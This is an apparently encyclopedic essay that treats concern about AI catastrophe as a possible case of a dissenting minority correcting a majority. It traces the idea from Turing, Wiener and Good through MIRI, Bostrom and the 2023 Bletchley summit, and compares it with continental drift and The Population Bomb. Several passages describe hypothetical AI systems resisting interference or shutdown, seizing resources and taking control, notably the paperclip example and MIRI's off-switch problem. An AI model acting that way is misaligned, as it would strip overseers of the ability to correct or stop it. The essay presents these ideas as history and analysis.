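# Concern about AI catastrophe as a case of a dissenting minority correcting the majority

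## What it takes for a minority to correct a majority

In 2007, a few writers and small organisations held that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe for humanity, and most experts who came across the idea thought it crankish. In 2023, heads of government were discussing it. The sequence of events is consistent with each of the explanations people give for this change, which are that the dissenters were right and were eventually listened to, that a well-funded campaign promoted the idea, or that publicity spread the fear and the fear drew more publicity.

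An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. Much of the worry is about misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

A heterodox minority is a small group holding a view that most of the people considered competent at the time reject or ignore. A contrarian is a person who disagrees with prevailing expert opinion, rightly or wrongly. Minority error correction, which is much rarer than either, happens when a majority gives up a mistake because of reasons or evidence that a minority put forward. Most of the difficulty is in showing that those reasons or that evidence caused the majority to change its view.

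### A test in five parts

An episode counts as minority error correction if all of these hold:

1. The view was a minority one among competent judges at the time.
2. The majority was in error.
3. The minority had reasons that bear on the truth of the view.
4. The majority moved because of those reasons, or because of the evidence they pointed to.
5. Conduct changed as well as talk.

A minority can meet some of the conditions without the others. Someone who forecasts a stock market crash every January will eventually be right against the experts, but without reasons that bear on the truth. A minority may also have excellent reasons, yet the majority may adopt its view for quite different ones.

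It is hard to tell whether the majority was wrong about a danger that has not arrived. Any mistake must be in its estimate of the probability. If the evidence supported a one-in-ten chance of disaster and the experts said one in a thousand, they were wrong even if the disaster never comes. If the disaster does come, that does not show that a low estimate was unreasonable when the experts made it.

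Majorities also make two kinds of error about dangers, and these need different remedies. They may give a danger too low a probability, which is an error of belief, or accept the probability and do nothing about it, which is an error of neglect. One householder thinks the river will never flood, while a neighbour accepts a one-in-ten chance every winter and still buys no sandbags. Better arguments about flood risk may help the householder, but not the neighbour, who already accepts the risk. The test requires changed conduct because experts can raise their estimates in a survey and go back to work exactly as before.

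### Mill's case for hearing the dissenter

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for letting dissenters speak. He argued that if society silences a dissenter who is right, everyone else loses the chance to exchange an error for a truth. Even if the dissenter is wrong, they lose something almost as valuable, the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged by a mistake. Mill added that a false opinion very commonly contains some part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks.

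Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and that people come to be right because they can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". They need discussion as well as experience because most facts have to be interpreted. Mill also considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may suppress opinions on the same basis. He answered that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent such attempts.

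Mill's argument justifies only giving dissenters a hearing. It applies equally to mistaken and correct dissenters, so it does not help a listener decide whom to believe. A majority can also lose the benefits of dissent without censorship. Mill observed that abuse from the prevailing side deters people from professing contrary opinions and from listening to those who do, and that holders of unpopular views can get a hearing only by "studied moderation of language".

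### How opinion shifts without correction

A group's public opinion can reverse even when hardly anyone changes their mind. This can happen under pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each thinks the others do not. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early case from the psychologist Daniel Katz, who surveyed American college students for his doctoral dissertation. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

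This condition ends when there is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A published count, or a statement signed by many respected people, can create common knowledge in a day, because each reader knows that the others are reading it too. Publishing the count corrects only what members of the group believe about one another, though from outside the result looks like mass persuasion. The effect on conduct can still be large. People around the world underestimate how much others worry about climate change, Miller reports, and people who think their concern is unusual are slower to act on it together. A group can therefore keep neglecting a problem even after its members have come to believe it is serious.

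In an availability cascade, by contrast, people come to believe a claim because others repeat it, whether or not it is true. This can work on people who had no settled view. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the mental shortcut of judging how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. Talk about a danger supplies examples, which make the danger seem likelier and lead to more talk. Some people join in because others appear to believe the claim and may know something (an informational cascade). Others doubt the claim but repeat it to win approval or avoid censure (a reputational cascade). The two reinforce each other, and activists who understand the process can try to start it.

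An informational cascade can lead a group to the wrong answer even when everyone in it reasons sensibly. In a simple version of the models that Kuran and Sunstein draw on, people say one after another whether a danger is real, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first speaker follows their hint. If the second speaker agrees, everyone afterwards has seen two hints pointing the same way and should go along with them, even if their own hint disagrees. If the second speaker's hint points the other way and they follow it, the two hints cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. Both hints in a pair are right four times in nine, and both are wrong one time in nine, so the first pair to agree is wrong one time in five. Everyone after that pair copies it, so the group is wrong just as often, however many people speak. If a hundred people pooled their hints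 instead, they would almost never be wrong.

The same arithmetic makes the queue right four times in five, so showing that a belief spread through a cascade does not refute it. Kuran and Sunstein list both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they think that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing public attention to neglected problems. Jan Leike's post on resigning from the AI company OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety was being neglected, drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post on resigning from its rival Anthropic in September 2026 gave a similar warning and passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the theory to this difference in audience. A cascade amplifies a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience is not evidence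 that Coxon's claim was better founded.

### Continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a 31-year-old German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. According to Hoffman's *The Tooth of Time* (2012), Wegener had been reading geology seriously for about four months.

Wegener had good reasons for thinking the continents had moved. Brazil and Gabon share fossil plants and animals, which geologists explained by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener answered that continental rock cannot sink to the ocean floor because it is lighter than the material it floats on. Glaciers of the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago, had also left marks in Australia, South Africa, India and South America, which made no sense if the continents had always been in their present places.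 If the continents were once joined, the ice sheets would fit into an area centred on the south pole and no larger than the area ice covered in the last ice ages.

He was also wrong about a lot. He looked for the cause of drift in the Earth's rotation and the tides, which are far too weak to move continents. His date for Greenland's separation from Europe was at least a hundred times too recent, so he predicted that they were moving apart by about two metres a year. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says the plates that carry the continents actually move 3 to 10 centimetres a year.

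Most geologists rejected continental drift in the 1920s, and Americans were especially hostile, although the theory had eminent supporters such as Reginald Daly at Harvard and Arthur Holmes in Britain. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* says that little more than half a century ago, only a few scientists thought it worth attention even as a working hypothesis. The usual explanation, repeated in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, is that the theory lacked a mechanism. Oreskes calls that explanation false. Holmes had proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust drag the continents along, and many geologists read the papers, but the opposition did not soften. Oreskes blames prior commitments instead, arguing that American geologists distrusted theories that came before their evidence and that drift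 seemed to contradict a model of how the crust floats, which had served them very well. Oreskes's explanation is more convincing because, as NASA Earth Observatory also notes, geologists later accepted moving plates without agreeing on what moves them.

New measurements changed the debate. In the 1950s British geophysicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that the continents had shifted relative to the poles. According to Ursula Marvin, as cited in *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, most geologists did not know the method well enough to appreciate the result. Further evidence came from the sea floor. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward, it should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. American and British scientists checked this against data from surveys that the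 US Navy's research office had supported for military purposes, and by 1966 they had confirmed it. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the framework for all of earth science.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that evidence moved the majority of geologists to accept drift, and argues instead that those who pictured a changing Earth came to hold the decisive university posts. The paper points to distinguished scientists who still rejected drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, but that was two years before the evidence from magnetic stripes on the sea floor was secure. In a later reply to critics, Pellegrini adds a survey, published in 1978, in which geologists' acceptance of the theory was largely independent of how well they knew the literature. The survey is evidence against the idea that each geologist weighed the stripes alone, but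 it fits equally well with the measurements persuading a few specialists and the rest trusting those specialists. New appointments also don't easily explain why most of the profession accepted drift within a few years of the sea-floor results, after able defenders had argued for it for half a century.

So the case passes, though not quite as the legend has it. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about how, and his arguments had not persuaded the majority when he died in 1930. He and his supporters kept alive a hypothesis that later measurements could confirm. The change in conduct is easy to find, because a scientific community's conduct is largely its research, and geologists rebuilt theirs around moving plates.

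In *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, Oreskes criticizes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who treats plate tectonics as a model of how scientists should reach agreement. Oreskes objects that Solomon values dissent without considering how it is used politically to attack sound evidence, including the evidence that links tobacco to cancer.

### The population bomb

Paul Ehrlich was an outsider too, a Stanford entomologist known for his work on butterflies. His paperback *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968, forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Hardly anyone noticed the book at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* (2018). After Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* in February 1970, thousands of letters arrived and the book rose quickly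 on the best-seller lists. Carson had him back in April for more than an hour, in front of tens of millions of viewers, according to the same article. The book went on to sell 3 million copies, according to Demsas (2026) in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

Anyone judging by reach in 1970 would have ranked Ehrlich far above Wegener, but the mass starvation Ehrlich forecast did not come. Famines commonly killed more than 10 million people a decade in the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, and did so as late as the 1960s; the toll has since fallen to between one and two million a decade, according to Our World in Data (2025), while the world's population has grown substantially. Ehrlich had forecast the deaths no matter what people did, so his forecast cannot be defended by saying that the warning prevented the disaster, though that defence is sometimes correct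 for other failed forecasts.

The book is also a poor example of lone dissent. Demographers were already warning that population growth would hold back poor countries, while followers of Thomas Malthus, the economist who had argued that population outruns food, feared for the whole planet. Big Think describes the evidence for the demographers' theory as scant and for the Malthusian one as nonexistent. Yet the two theories reinforced each other and alarmed the American public and foreign governments, which is close to a textbook availability cascade.

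Conduct still changed. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. Ehrlich's book was one of many influences on the climate in which this happened, and nobody can say how much of the campaign it was responsible for. But according to Demsas, Ehrlich had wanted the United States to help with coercive sterilisation in India by sending helicopters and surgical instruments.

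## How the concern spread, from 1951 to 2023

The idea that thinking machines might take control from people spread slowly. Alan Turing raised it in radio talks in 1951, and governments held their first summit on it in 2023. For most of those 72 years, its supporters talked mainly to one another. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, reached tens of millions of television viewers less than two years after his paperback came out.

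### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC discussion programme in 1951. Supposing for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, he thought they would soon outstrip human powers and that people would then have to expect them to take control. He predicted opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he considered such machines a remote prospect, and said that if they came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium.

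In 1949, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote an essay on the coming machine age at the invitation of the *New York Times*, but according to the paper's reporter John Markoff, it never appeared. Ten years later Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). It started from checkers programs that learned from their past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them.

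Wiener saw two dangers in such machines. They work faster than people can follow, so their operators may not understand what a machine is doing until it has done it. They also pursue the aim they are given, which may differ from the one their owner meant. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped it. A machine that learned warfare from war games could win on points but sacrifice the country's survival if the scoring left out what the country cared about. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...".

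Wiener complained that many people had already dismissed such dangers because they believed nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, made that objection in a reply to *Science* a few months later.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, made the argument that later writers quote most. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever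 needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good later changed his mind. In 1998 Good, then 82, wrote in a biographical note for an award that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony. Good's former assistant gave Barrat a copy more than ten years later, after Good had died.

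By the 1990s most of the discussion was about the "singularity", a point at which technical progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, warned in 1993 that it might cause human extinction, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to go well. In a 2003 book about threats to civilisation, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, placed both of them at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, take the risk seriously but call Rees's scepticism "perfectly reasonable", since nobody had yet offered a formal framework or observations to support such large claims. If they are right, the majority was not making much of a mistake at the time. Rees later co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, in 2012.

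### Yudkowsky's reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online in 1996, when he was 17. He found readers on email lists for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. The lists included Extropians and, from February 2000, SL4. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute's own history, its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

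*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how Yudkowsky came to think this a mistake. In the late 1990s he wanted a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible, preferably by trying every method at once. He believed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, because a mind more intelligent than ours would also be morally better. Then he began working full time on how to give an AI a morality. At first he treated this as a contingency plan in case his views on morality were wrong, and he gradually raised his estimate of that chance to 10 per cent and then 20. Even in 2001 he intended to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He later regretted conceding so gradually, because no single concession was big enough to make him rethink the whole plan.

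MIRI dates its turn to between 2000 and 2003, but its tax forms make the turn look even slower. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on the Timelines wiki, reproduces the statements of purpose from those forms. As late as 2009, they began with developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI. In 2013, the stated purpose became ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, whoever achieved it.

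The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom was meanwhile working on the same danger at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from its foundation in 2005 until 2024. His papers separated two claims that are easily confused. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very capable system need not be kind. Instrumental convergence holds that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that goal-seeking systems would develop such "drives".

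Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and fights off anyone who would reduce the output. Telling it to stop after a million does not obviously help. Burden and colleagues explain that it can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

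### Blogs, summits and donors

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, a community blog. Much of what he wrote in these years was about reasoning and its common failures, with AI as one subject among several. He had explained the purpose of such writing to the SL4 list in 2003, when he said that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped a book on rationality would attract them. In 2009 the institute said that LessWrong was one of its main places for recruiting, and that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. According to Timelines, several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky published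 in instalments from 2010.

The first large outside donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. A few months later the institute held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford, and it continued the conferences until 2012. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, joined in a similar matching offer of up to $125,000 at the end of 2010. These were large sums for such a small organisation. In 2009 it reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's first match.

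Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, was unconvinced. He talked to the institute's staff in 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn about its work. In May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Karnofsky later led the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had given the institute over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

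Academic AI researchers had paid little attention to any of this. In December 2009, though, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which mentioned Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that is reliably good for humanity, and cited him. Universities around the world taught from the book, so students could now learn about the idea in a course rather than on a mailing list.

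### Famous names and an open letter

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking published an article in the *Huffington Post* with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They added that the effects of AI would depend in the near future on who controlled it, and in the long run on whether anyone could control it.

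Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) called the book a curious sort of best-seller, dense and philosophical. Most of its ideas were not new. Bostrom had applied the methods of analytic philosophy to what Khatchadourian called "a messy corpus of ideas that emerged at the margins of academic thought". The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important, Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Bostrom's supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that helped start the environmental movement. In October Musk warned an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that AI would supersede humans.

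Newspapers could now link the danger to people their readers had heard of. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, then tried to win over AI researchers. In January 2015 it brought many of them together with people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The wording was mild enough for people who had no fear of extinction to sign. An accompanying list of research priorities went further, explaining that a system pursuing a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Musk gave $10 million for the research.

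### How the dismissal changed

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published in May 2015, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described how people's reasons for dismissing the concern had changed. When he first became interested, in about 2007, people usually told him to come back when anyone except "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of other prominent people said publicly that they were worried, the usual reply was that a few academics and businesspeople might believe it, but no real expert in AI did. *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". Another outlet imagined Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and then Baidu, putting his head in his hands whenever Musk or Hawking talked about it. Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics,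 usually Ng and Yann LeCun.

He answered with a list of ten highly respected living researchers, plus Turing and Good. Russell was on it, as were Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). The list disproves the claim that no real expert took the subject seriously. It is weaker evidence that many experts were afraid, because Alexander also included people who expected very powerful AI fairly soon but did not necessarily fear it. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea of robots taking over as humanity's heirs, and Andrew Davison of Imperial College London would not say much about whether the changes would be good.

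Alexander also doubted that there was much of a controversy. In his account, both sceptics and believers thought that a couple of bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. They differed only in which point they emphasised. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, reported this conclusion to the Future of Life Institute's readers as encouraging news. It was true of the moderates on both sides in 2015, but they could agree partly because the believers were asking for so little.

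Russell also reported that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue very seriously.

### Inside machine learning

David Krueger saw the second kind of dismissal first-hand. He had taken Geoffrey Hinton's free online course on neural networks in late 2012, just as Hinton's group in Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The group used deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data instead of having programmers write the rules. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably a century away, but now thought it was more like a couple of decades. In 2013 he joined the University of Montreal, one of the few centres of deep learning, to study under Yoshua Bengio.

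In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger writes that he expected AI experts to have good reasons not to worry about extinction, to look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have really thought about it. He found that mostly they had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

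The argument became widespread after *Superintelligence* was published. Bengio thought the people raising the alarm had read too much science fiction, and he went on Radio Canada to play down their concerns. He sent the interview to the group's mailing list along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and that the institute had understated the urgency in its research priorities, probably to win wider support. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger vividly remembers Bengio pointing out in a conversation around this time that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

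Krueger took part in the dispute and is recalling it more than a decade later, so his low opinion of the other side's arguments should be discounted somewhat. But his email from the time already makes the points he makes now. He also thinks his colleagues engaged only because the newspapers had annoyed them and they felt they had to defend their field in public, not because Bostrom had interested them.

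Even Russell's standing did little to persuade people in Krueger's circle, who dismissed him as an old-school researcher from before deep learning. By 2016 the mockery had largely given way to politeness. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Bengio had come to consider the concern valid and was glad that a few people were thinking about it, but he saw more pressing problems. Still, Krueger later told Canada's parliament that for most of his time in the field extinction was a taboo topic, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

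### The first technical agendas

People worried about AI also tried to turn the danger into problems that computer scientists could work on. In 2013 MIRI, newly renamed, cut back its public outreach to focus on mathematics. One problem it studied was how to design a system that lets people switch it off. Suppose a system acts to get the highest possible score, and its designers must decide how many points it gets for letting someone shut it down. If it gets too few, it will resist, and if it gets too many, it will try to make people press the off switch. If the points are set so that the system is indifferent to being shut down, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. A MIRI team showed that each option had a fault of this kind, and left the problem open.

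*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists five research agendas from these years. MIRI produced one in 2014 and another in 2016, and Russell and colleagues wrote the list of priorities that went with the 2015 letter. The fourth, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), was mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI and used everyday examples, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. A team led by Jan Leike at DeepMind wrote the fifth in 2018.

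With agendas like these, a student could work on safety in an ordinary machine learning department, but extinction got little attention. As of 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical agenda that discussed it explicitly and at length. They suggest several reasons. Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, and authors prefer to present it as a way to solve those. Computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do, and the association with science fiction put some academics off.

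A survey in 2016 went to 1,634 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond, but the answers show that many researchers would give the danger a substantial probability in a confidential questionnaire several years before they would publicly put their names to the concern.

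### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Earlier language models could do much of what it did, but few people outside the field had tried them. OpenAI released a considerably stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with starting a much wider discussion of extinction than any before.

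Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and also raised propaganda and the loss of jobs. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed it. More than 30,000 people eventually did, but no major laboratory paused. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes all the signatories as experts, but anyone could sign online and some of the early signatures were fakes, so the total is better evidence of the letter's reach than of expert opinion.

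Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers on the social effects of AI replied that talk of imaginary future minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing to real people. As it became harder to claim that no real expert was worried, more of the opposition made this argument or said that the companies were exaggerating the power of their own products.

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. At the end of March he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large training runs, and that if someone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, he expected "literally everyone on Earth will die". A reporter quoted those words to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether the worry was crazy. In *Facing ai extinction*, published in *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) wrote that Jean-Pierre could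 not suppress her laughter, and used the incident to ask why more experts weren't weighing in.

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning, by then the field's dominant method. He had not signed the pause letter, and said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked at Google. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Three days later the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House.

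Krueger had meanwhile proposed a much shorter statement, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no forecast, no explanation of how extinction might happen and no policy, so people who disagreed about all of this could sign it. The Center said that experts could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern.

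Hinton and Bengio were the first two names on the list. The heads of the three leading companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Russell, Gates and several hundred professors, engineers and executives. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign and continued to call such fears overblown. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed but then explained on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He took the sentence to mean that the danger deserved serious attention, much as pandemics do. In October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the "doomsayers" as the loudest faction in the debate.

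### The summit at Bletchley Park

Governments responded within weeks of the extinction statement. In June Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street six days before the statement, and the official account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement out in her annual address to the European Parliament. At the end of October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results.

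The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines over games of chess during the war. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether on purpose or by accident. They named loss of control among the concerns but did not use the word "extinction". They agreed to meet again, but accepted no binding limits on what anyone could build. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models.

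The table sets out the route by stages. A gatekeeper here is anyone who could decide whether the idea reached the next audience.

| Stage | Main channels | Gatekeepers | Whom the idea reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1965 | Radio talks, a lecture in *Science*, a technical paper | Broadcasters and editors | Scientists and some of the public, but no lasting movement |
| 1996–2005 | Email lists, personal websites | Hardly any, since members could post freely | Transhumanists, the first recruits and donors |
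| 2006–2013 | Blogs, fan fiction, Singularity Summits, academic papers | Donors, charity evaluators, textbook authors | Programmers, technology investors, a few academics |
| 2014–2015 | A best-selling book, newspapers, an open letter | Publishers, journalists, famous endorsers | The general public, some leading AI researchers |
| 2016–2022 | Technical agendas, workshops, laboratory mailing lists | Supervisors, peer reviewers, research managers | Students and younger researchers in machine learning |
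| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT, two open letters, press interviews, a summit | Eminent scientists, heads of AI companies, ministers | Governments and a mass audience |

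## The view that a sound warning was heard, and the dispute over whether it helped

The most favourable reading of this history is that a small group saw a real danger, had good reasons for fearing it, and after about twenty years got people in power to listen. The dissenters' own accounts are weak evidence for this reading, since most people think they themselves were right all along. Better evidence comes from someone who publicly rejected the warning, later accepted it and explained the mistake.

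### Matthews's reversal

In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Matthews knew them mostly as people who bought mosquito nets for poor countries and campaigned against cages for hens. At the conference most of them wanted to talk about AI, and Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed an AI takeover on the main panel.

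Matthews described the conference in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do much for the world's poorest people. He blamed the dominance of white men from the technology industry, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Some effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement's point had always been to challenge received wisdom. Organisers stopped letting journalists quote people freely at later conferences, which Matthews attributes to his article.

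Matthews objected to the reasoning itself. Attendees told him that 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future, so even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would save more lives than any work on poverty. By that arithmetic, lowering the risk by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> saves a trillion lives on average, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Matthews answered that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". Ball (2021) reprinted the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*.

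In 2026 Matthews retracted his verdict, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". At the conference he had met Chris Olah, who then worked on AI at Google. Olah went on to more or less found mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, and to co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then writing a philosophy doctorate, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Matthews had thought that devoting a career to AI was a bad bet, but these three succeeded beyond anything he had imagined.

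He traces his mistake to two rules of thumb. One was that institutions would already have reacted to a real danger. Computer scientists would have issued joint statements, as climate scientists had, and insurers and banks would have been preparing for a shock. The other was that he could ignore anything that sounded like futurism, though he doubts he could have put this rule into words at the time. He thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but he felt that a machine that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination.

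The joint statement came in May 2023, almost eight years after the conference, and anyone following the first rule would have had to wait until then. The rule was also a poor guide to what scientists believed in the meantime. Many machine learning researchers acknowledged a substantial risk in the 2016 survey but kept quiet in public, some of them, according to Krueger, out of fear for their careers. Matthews could therefore infer little about their opinions from their silence. If insurers wait for scientists to speak and scientists wait for one another, they all take the others' silence as reassurance.

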